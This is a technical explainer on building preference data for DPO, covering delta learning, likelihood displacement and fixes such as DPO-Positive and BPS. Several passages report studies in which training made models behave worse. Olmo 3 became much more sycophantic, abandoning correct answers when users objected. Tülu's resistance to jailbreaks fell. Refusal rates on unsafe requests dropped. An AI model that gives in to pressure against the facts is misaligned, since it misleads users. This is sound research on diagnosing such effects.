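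ALMoST's reward model agreed with human labels on 65.2% of pairs, the same as a model trained on 11,738 human labels. Without the filter for phrases and length, its accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% from always picking the longer answer. That filter makes chosen answers longer on average, so it may have taught the reward model to prefer length. But with the filter, the reward model beat the length rule by 5.8 points, so it must have learned something else too.

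SPIN needs only one model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model that has had SFT and have it answer the SFT prompts. They label each reference answer, which they treat as human-written, as better than the model's own. After training on these pairs with a loss much like DPO's, the new model answers the prompts again for the next round. With 50,000 prompts, a 7B model's average on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT either did not improve it or made it worse.

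SPIN assumes that the reference answer is better. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer says it has no current data but buses have historically been the most popular. The model's answer gives exact percentages and puts cars first. The reference answer is more open about its uncertainty, but the label doesn't establish which answer is right about Southampton. The assumption also becomes less reliable as the model improves, because more of its answers will be as good as the references.

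DITTO, a 2024 method, adapts a model to one person's style using a handful of demonstrations. It ranks the demonstrations above the current model's samples, and samples from later checkpoints (saved versions of the model) above samples from earlier ones. The second ranking assumes that training keeps bringing the model closer to the person's style. If the model starts to memorize the demonstrations, its newer samples may get worse while the labels still rank them higher.

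### Why the chosen answer doesn't have to be strong

SPIN has a ceiling, which follows from the ideal score $\log(p/q)$ derived earlier. Combining that score with DPO's exact solution gives the policy that training aims for:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In SPIN, the rejected answers come from the reference model, so $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta = 1$, $q$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave $p$, the distribution of the reference answers in the dataset. Chen and colleagues prove that their objective reaches its optimum only when the model matches this distribution. In theory, then, SPIN trains the model to imitate the dataset more closely.

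If both answers come from other models, no terms cancel, and the student can improve even when both models are worse than it is. Suppose the student answers 80% of questions correctly, the model that writes the chosen answers 60%, and the model that writes the rejected ones 40%. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 1.5 and that of a wrong one by two thirds, before normalization. The student's odds of answering correctly rise from 4:1 to 9:1, which raises its accuracy to 90%.

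*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that this works in practice, and calls the quality difference between the two answers the "delta". Its pilot study used UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, after removing every answer from a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. The study trained two Llama models on the rest, once with SFT on the chosen answers and once with DPO on the pairs. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

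| Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training both models to imitate weak answers made them worse, while training them to prefer those answers over even weaker ones helped slightly. However, a strong AI judge assigned UltraFeedback's labels, so they weren't based on how the answers were produced.

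In a controlled experiment without a judge, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2, so the direction of the preference mattered. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered the average to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain from DPO is small, but none of the chosen answers was better than what the model could already write. The paper also tested the idea on the number of bold headings in an answer, where the effect was much larger.

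### Matching the Tülu 3 data

Tülu 3 is a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3. To make its preference data, the developers had many models, including some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the prompts, apart from duplicates, and replaced the answers with those of two small models from a single family. It always labeled the larger model's answer as the better one.

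The paper then trained the 8B version of Tülu 3, taken from after its SFT stage, on each dataset. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many models | 63.0 |

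The best small pair matched the original data. However, Qwen 2.5 3B was a stronger teacher than the averages suggest. It solves 63.1% of the MATH benchmark, about twice as many problems as Tülu did before DPO (31.2%), so Tülu's improvement to 42.6% may have come from a better teacher. The results on instruction following (IFEval) are better evidence that a weaker model's answers can improve a stronger one. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 64.0% there, yet Tülu improved from 71.3% to 78.6%. With the Llama pair, Tülu's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the model that wrote the preferred answers scores 75.7%.

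Labeling the larger model's answer as the better one was fairly accurate. These labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9. So if GPT-4o's labels were correct, about a fifth of the size-based labels were wrong, but these errors did little harm.

The paper also built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Once the model that wrote the chosen answers was about as good as Tülu, using a better one helped little further.

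Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Training made both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, which may be especially harmful, according to the paper, when even the rejected answer is much better than what Tülu would write. So although the larger model's answers were better on average, training on these pairs taught Tülu to avoid good answers.

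### The argument from logistic regression

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves, in a much simpler setting, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls on. A vector $\theta^*$ defines this plane. The student $\theta_0$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ are also vectors, and each one's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$.

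Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's label less likely. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. The average update points in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three angles to $\theta^*$. The update's component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however weak both are. The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. If $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three normalized vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$, the student initially improves when

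$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

The right side is large if the chosen teacher makes the same errors as the student. If their errors are random and there are many dimensions, the errors are nearly perpendicular and the right side is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of random teacher pairs help if $d$ is above 2,000. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors build up.

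The theorem depends heavily on the errors being random. In the same example, the left side is about 0.096. The right side would be equally large, and the benefit would disappear, if the chosen teacher's errors had a correlation of just 0.25 with the student's and the rejected teacher's had none. The proof explains how delta learning can work, but it doesn't show that a given pair of models will help, because language models learn from similar text and often share mistakes.

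### A study in which single pairs failed

In October 2026, Curci and colleagues reported much worse results. They started with the preference data made for OLMo2-1B, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but generated new answers with one pair of models at a time, always labeling the larger model's answer as better. They used five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma 2 families.

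The original data raised the average of OLMo2-1B, again taken from after its SFT stage, by 4.80 points on four benchmarks. The single pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, with individual results between −0.88 and +0.67. Curci and colleagues also trained four finished chat models on the same data and tested them on seven benchmarks:

| Student | Original data | Average of five single pairs |
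|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 |

The only single pairs to match the original data did so with Mistral, which hardly improved with any data.

Curci and colleagues blame artifacts such as length. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B's was longer than Gemma 2 9B's in 87%. In the original data, the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo2 pairs had almost no length gap, yet they did worse with OLMo2-1B than the Qwen3 pairs did.

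Formatting differences may partly explain the poor results. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 features of answers to math problems, such as bold text and boxed results, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers. Chance on their measure would be 50%, and the classifier scored 83% on an OLMo2 pair and 100% on another pair. During DPO, students also learned to rank single-pair data correctly much more often than the original data, but they didn't do better on benchmarks. This fits the formatting explanation, but larger differences in real quality would also make pairs easier to rank. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that these differences caused the poor results.

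### What might explain the disagreement

Artifacts alone don't explain why *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* got such different results, since it used fixed pairs too. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain it either, because both papers tested instruction following, truthfulness, competition math and grade-school math. On those four, the best small pair raised Tülu's scores by about 9 points on average, while Curci and colleagues' pairs didn't raise OLMo2-1B's.

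Different prompts are also an unlikely cause. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained OLMo-2-7B on prompts from that model's own preference data, which its developers had built in nearly the same way as Tülu's. Preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised the average score by 5.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the original answers. So single pairs can work for an OLMo 2 model, at least a larger one.

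The students differed more. Tülu and OLMo-2-7B had been through only SFT, while most of Curci and colleagues' students were finished chat models, which may have less left to learn. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, finished Llama models also gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points. But this difference doesn't explain the result for OLMo2-1B, which had also been through only SFT, or why the original data still helped most of the chat models.

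For OLMo2-1B, some of the rejected answers may have been too good. In two of the five pairs, they came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the student, which solves 67.5% of grade-school math problems while the student solves 51.9%. In another, they came from Gemma 2 9B, which solves 79.5%. These three pairs lowered the student's average, while the other two, which used Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected answers, raised it by 0.46 and 0.67 points. The drops resemble Tülu's decline when even the rejected answers came from large models. However, OLMo2 32B over 1B was the best pair for two of the chat models, and no pair came close to the 4.80-point gain from the original data.

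The training settings could also explain the damage. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often made models much worse with single-pair data, so they also tried rates as low as $10^{-8}$. They see this sensitivity as further evidence of a problem with the data. But a model may barely change at such low rates, and several of their results are within a few tenths of a point of zero. Blank and colleagues trained the 7B Olmo 3 at $10^{-6}$ to prefer Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 56.3% to 57.7%, so single-pair data doesn't always cause damage at that rate.

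The chosen and rejected answers also differed in length, the most obvious artifact, and neither paper tested this difference, which was in opposite directions in the two studies. In the Qwen 2.5 data used for Tülu, rejected answers were longer on average (777 tokens against 709), apparently because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues removed all answers that reached the limit, and in their Qwen3 and Gemma pairs the chosen answers were usually longer.

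My best guess is a combination of the student, the generators and the learning rate, but the two studies changed too many things at once to tell.

 A useful test would be to train OLMo2-1B on the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked for Tülu, with the same range of learning rates.

### What pooling the generators repaired

The original data has both more generators and an AI judge, so comparing against it changes two things at once. To separate them, Curci and colleagues also tried more generators without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew a model from one tier to write the chosen answer and a model from a lower tier to write the rejected one. They also tested a pool of seven models that had all appeared in the single pairs.

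| Student | Single pairs | Seven models | Nine models | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model pool closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap for three students, but it closed none of the gap for Mistral. Most of the gain was in instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.11 points in instruction following but lost 3.11 points on grade-school math and 2.72 on a coding test.

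Curci and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of generators. The seven-model pool tests this more fairly because it mixes the same models instead of adding new ones. It helped much less in the three students that gained from the nine-model pool, so some of the larger pool's benefit may come from which models it contains. The remaining gap to the original data could be due to the judge, the judge's larger choice of answers, or both.

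### How Olmo 3 learned to give in

A fixed pair can also pass on a trait that none of its examples seems to show. Blank and colleagues found this in August 2026 when they studied sycophancy in Olmo 3, whose developers had adopted delta learning. Its preference data has three parts:

- 125,000 pairs with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B,
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 models, and
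- 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The user then objects without naming another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagrees. The test uses 11 such objections and 1,000 questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first, so any change of answer is a mistake.

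Olmo 3 gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after the final stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The rate was 21.1% after training on only the pairs selected by GPT-4.1 and 38.1% after training on only the Qwen3 pairs (the paper's main text gives 35%). When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels of the Qwen3 pairs, the rate fell to 0.6%. Reversal isn't a usable fix, because the model also learned to answer like Qwen3-0.6B. Its MMLU accuracy dropped from 56.3% to 39.3%, and about a fifth of its MMLU answers contained no readable choice.

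The same thing happened with Tülu 3. Its original preference data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but answers from the two Qwen3 models to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

Blank and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on many other pairs of teachers. The formula for the ideal policy suggests that the student's sycophancy should depend on the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates, $s_C$ for the chosen model and $s_R$ for the rejected one. The logarithm of this ratio, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, predicted the student's rate fairly well, accounting for about three quarters of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs.

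| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Olmo 3's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7% | 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2 32B over OLMo-2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
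| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B gives in more than three times as often as Qwen3-32B, but using it as the chosen model produced a less sycophantic student because the model it was paired with also gives in often. With Qwen3-32B as the chosen model, Olmo 3 became nearly three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B itself. The same extrapolation lets two weak teachers improve a stronger student, but here it amplified an unwanted trait.

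The pairs of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B don't fit the pattern. Preferring the 14B model's answers nearly doubled the student's sycophancy rate, and preferring the 4B model's answers halved it. The 14B model is slightly less sycophantic, so preferring its answers should have lowered the rate a little. In this case the student's sycophancy followed the size of the chosen model rather than its measured sycophancy. Perhaps large and small Qwen3 models differ in some broader way that affects how Olmo 3 responds to pressure, and the teachers' sycophancy rates reflect that difference only roughly.

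### Why filtering hardly helped

Olmo 3's preference data contains hardly any sycophantic examples, so deleting them probably wouldn't solve the problem. Only 4% of the data consists of conversations with several turns, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 examples in which a user corrects the model on a fact. The model wrongly gave in to none of these corrections. They also had an AI judge look for answers that endorse a user's false belief. When only one of the two answers did so, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so by this measure the labels discourage sycophancy.

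Blank and colleagues next tried a method that compares a model's internal activations to find the examples behind a change in behavior. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 examples it ranked highest had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior. Here, removing as many as 60,000 had little effect. Another method, which selects examples that push a model toward a chosen behavior, did no better. Training on the 25,000 examples it ranked most sycophantic produced a rate of sycophancy less than three points higher than training on random examples did.

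The amount of data mattered much more. With random samples of the Qwen3 pairs, the rate was 14.3% after 10,000 examples, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over the whole dataset, with each example contributing very little. Removing even a large share of the data therefore leaves enough to produce the full effect.

SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that train on both chosen and rejected answers raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%. The contrast between the two models seems to matter more than the content of the chosen answers.

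The test covers only one kind of sycophancy, on factual multiple-choice questions, in student models with 7B and 8B parameters. It also excludes objections that name a specific wrong answer. Olmo 3 already gave in to those 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so preference training can't have caused that weakness.

### What "stronger model" means as a label

A label based on model strength reflects the intended values only to the extent that the difference between the two models does. In the Qwen3 data, the chosen model has more knowledge but is also more sycophantic, and DPO trained Olmo 3 toward both traits. Judging each pair separately wouldn't reveal this, because the chosen answer can be better in nearly every pair even when the isolation assumption fails across the dataset.

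Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) may be another such trait. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that Tülu's average score for resisting them fell from 90.1% to 74.7% after it was trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers over Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. The paper suggests this happened because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak, scoring 57.6% against the 1.5B model's 71.1%. That can't be the only reason, because Tülu's score also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pair, whose larger model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and to 79.1% with the original data. The paper also suggests that the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

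A more capable model doesn't always have worse traits. OLMo-2 32B is more accurate than OLMo-2 7B and less sycophantic. Training Olmo 3 to prefer the 32B model's answers left its sycophancy almost unchanged at 11.9% and raised its MMLU accuracy to 57.6%, about as much as the Qwen3 pair did. Developers can therefore test both teachers for sycophancy, resistance to jailbreaks and other important traits before generating any data, and choose a pair in which the preferred model does better on them. Blank and colleagues recommend teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, or a judge that selects from many models. The results for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B show that testing the teachers isn't enough, so developers need to run the same tests on the trained student.

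## How preference optimization uses a degraded response

Olmo 3 became more sycophantic than either model that wrote its training answers. DPO can overshoot like this because it trains a model on the difference between two answers and sets no target for either.

### Two forces and one weight

Call $m = \beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \rho_\theta(x,y_r)]$ the margin of a pair, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

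$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets raises the chosen answer's probability, and the second lowers the rejected answer's probability. SFT on the chosen answers would use only the first term and give every answer the same weight.

In DPO, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ on each pair depends on the margin $m$, which measures how well the model already separates the two responses. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, regardless of the difference in quality. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and to about 0.007, or 1/75 of its starting value, at a margin of 5. A pair that sets a good answer against gibberish reaches a large margin quickly, so it soon has little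 influence on training.

Pairs with the wrong label keep their influence as training continues. Suppose 950 of 1,000 pairs have the right label and a margin of 5, while 50 have the wrong label and a margin of −5. The 50 mislabeled pairs then have a total weight of about 50, compared with about 6 for the 950 correctly labeled pairs. Failed degradations can therefore do more harm late in training, when the easy pairs have almost no influence.

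### Which tokens a degraded copy trains

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so any opening that the two answers share cancels exactly. Suppose the chosen answer is a passage $a$ followed by a passage $b$, and the rejected copy stops after $a$. The difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, a) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{end} \mid x, a).$$

DPO then trains the model to continue with $b$ instead of stopping, and $a$ gets no direct training at all.

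If the edit changes 5 mg to 50 mg early in a summary, the text before the dose cancels out of the DPO loss because it is the same in both versions. The words after the dose are also the same, but they don't cancel because they follow different numbers. DPO makes them more likely after "5 mg" and less likely after "50 mg". Because the two contexts are so similar, these updates largely oppose each other, and the downward one can also make the correct summary less likely.

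### When both answers become less likely

DPO "does not directly constrain" the absolute likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026). Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 20 and that of the rejected answer by 70. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 5 and the loss is almost zero, although the chosen answer is now about 500 million times less likely. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair.

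Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability shifts to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. They demonstrated both in a very small experiment where a model had to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the model on the preferred tokens with SFT, then on a single prompt with DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

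| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes" |

Training a language model to prefer "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes" because of how the model scores tokens. It represents the context as a vector and has a vector for each possible token. A token scores higher when its vector has a larger inner product with the context vector. A DPO step moves the context vector along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors.

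Suppose each token has two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how casual: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises "Yes" the most. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", so similar answers make a fall in its probability more likely but don't guarantee it.

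Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and an AI judge marked refusals as better than compliance. But the models already refused so often that both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and a reward model ranked those pairs. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drop wasn't a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

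To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the sums of the context vectors over all tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_c, s_r\rangle - \|s_c\|^2.$$

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a different level of this score. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall. The number of changed words is therefore an unreliable warning sign, but the answers in UltraFeedback were written separately, so these results don't establish what happens with one-word edits.

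The score also suggests that the kind of degradation matters. If the sums grow in proportion to length, a copy cut in half scores about $-\tfrac12\|s_c\|^2$, a copy with a tiny edit scores about 0, and a copy padded by half scores about $+\tfrac12\|s_c\|^2$. Padded copies help correct a preference for length, but by this measure they have the greatest risk of displacement. The rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, too.

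### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Arka Pal and colleagues had already proposed a fix, DPO-Positive, in the 2024 paper *Smaug*. It subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \rho_\theta(x,y_r) - \lambda\max(0,\,-\rho_\theta(x,y_c))\big]\Big).$$

In the earlier example, $\rho$ was −20 for the chosen answer and −70 for the rejected one. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty changes the margin from 5 to −5, so the pair regains nearly its full weight and keeps it until the chosen answer's $\rho$ recovers.

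A simpler remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, much as Xu and colleagues did for their error-injected math steps. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. For construction labels, though, such filtering could discard many near misses, which are valuable because the two answers are similar.

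Another approach changes how DPO penalizes drift from the reference model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on the answers in the dataset. If an answer's probability is $t$ times its original value, this penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy cuts both the preferred and the rejected answer to at most 37% of their original probability.

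Their method, SquaredPO, uses $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ instead, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In practice, this replaces the fixed $\beta$ with $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for each answer, so a further fall in an answer's probability is penalized more heavily once the answer has become unlikely. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the untrained model's.

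| Passes through the data | DPO's win rate | SquaredPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in all three later passes, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's win rate never rose clearly above a tie, so in this experiment it prevented damage without producing much improvement.

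Displacement probably matters most where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO harmed math and reasoning, and its own method treats pairs with small margins separately. In open-ended conversation, much of the probability that the chosen answer loses may go to other good answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely stopped the chosen answers from losing probability. That stability does not by itself make a better model, and the paper also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original DPO.

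### A direction without a stopping point

Even when the chosen answer stays likely, a preference pair doesn't show how much the model should change. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this by counting bold headings in answers. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
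| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Preferring three headings to two led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading, although it already used more than three. The control with three headings in both answers barely changed it, so the difference between the answers caused the jump. (SFT on nine headings also overshot, so DPO isn't the only method that can do this.)

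A reward of $w$ per heading explains the result. Each pair differs by one heading, so a margin of 5 requires $w = 5$. An answer with 80 headings then has an implied reward of 400. Training can't correct this because the data contains no answer with too many headings.

If every rejected answer is too short, too blunt or too uncertain, the model may become long-winded, flattering or overconfident. Adding pairs in which the rejected answer has the opposite fault would discourage this overcorrection. For example, the preferred answer could have six headings, while the rejected answer has two in some pairs and twelve in others, so that neither more nor fewer headings is always better.

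### When the rejected answer suits another prompt

A degraded answer may be bad only for the prompt it answers. A hospital summary that stops after the warfarin dose is incomplete, but it would be a good answer to a doctor who asked only about medication. If training always rejects such summaries, the model may avoid them even when someone wants one.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, address this by using the same two answers twice, with opposite labels under different prompts. Their method (BPS) starts with answers that break some of a prompt's checkable rules, such as using three bullet points instead of two:

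1. The model in training, Qwen3 4B, answers the prompt and satisfies some of the rules but not all.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives a hint, and Qwen rewrites its answer. If the rewrite satisfies every rule, it becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.
3. If the original is otherwise sound, Gemini writes a new prompt that it does satisfy, for example one that asks for three bullet points.
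4. An AI judge checks that the original is now clearly better than the rewrite. If so, the method adds a pair with the labels reversed.
5. Ordinary DPO trains Qwen on all the pairs.

The method produced 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. It excludes answers with factual errors, because an error such as a wrong warfarin dose is wrong under any honest prompt. The reversed labels depend on an AI judge as well as on how the pairs were constructed, but people who compared the answers for 200 held-out prompts agreed with 99% of these labels.

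Wang and colleagues then tested whether DPO's implied reward ranked 146 held-out pairs of answers correctly under both prompts.

| Training pairs | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, 282 of them duplicated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary pairs and 282 with mechanically altered rules | 95.9% | 32.9% |
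| BPS | 100.0% | 62.3% |

When trained on ordinary pairs alone, the model learned to reject the answers almost regardless of the prompt. BPS raised the average margin under the new prompt from −0.349 to 0.011. An untrained model has a margin of 0 by definition, so BPS mostly undid the unwanted effect of the ordinary pairs and taught the reverse preference only weakly.

The benchmark results follow a similar pattern:

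| Test | Before training | Ordinary pairs | BPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| Multilingual conversation, first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Multilingual conversation, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| Simulated airline service tasks | 36.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Average answer length on IFBench (tokens) | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

Training on ordinary pairs made answers nearly four times as long, perhaps because longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rule. It also pushed the average implied reward of the chosen answers below zero by step 100, a sign of likelihood displacement. With BPS, the average stayed positive.

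Some of the benefit doesn't come from matching prompts to answers. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the new prompts among the reversed pairs, the third-turn score was 68.3, about halfway between the scores for ordinary pairs and BPS. Reversed pairs may help partly by weakening the general push against the rejected answers. The gain on IFEval is also less certain than the 2.9 points in the table, since BPS led ordinary pairs by an average of 1.0 point over three training runs.

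### How bad should the rejected answer be?

Rejected answers that are too similar to the chosen ones can cause displacement, and very bad ones soon lose their influence. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, looked for the best gap in quality between the two by sampling many answers to each prompt and scoring them with a reward model. The usual method takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. With this method, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though more samples should give a better chosen answer.

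The rejected answers caused the decline. With 400 samples and the highest-scoring answer always chosen, the win rate depended heavily on which answer they rejected:

| Score of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% |
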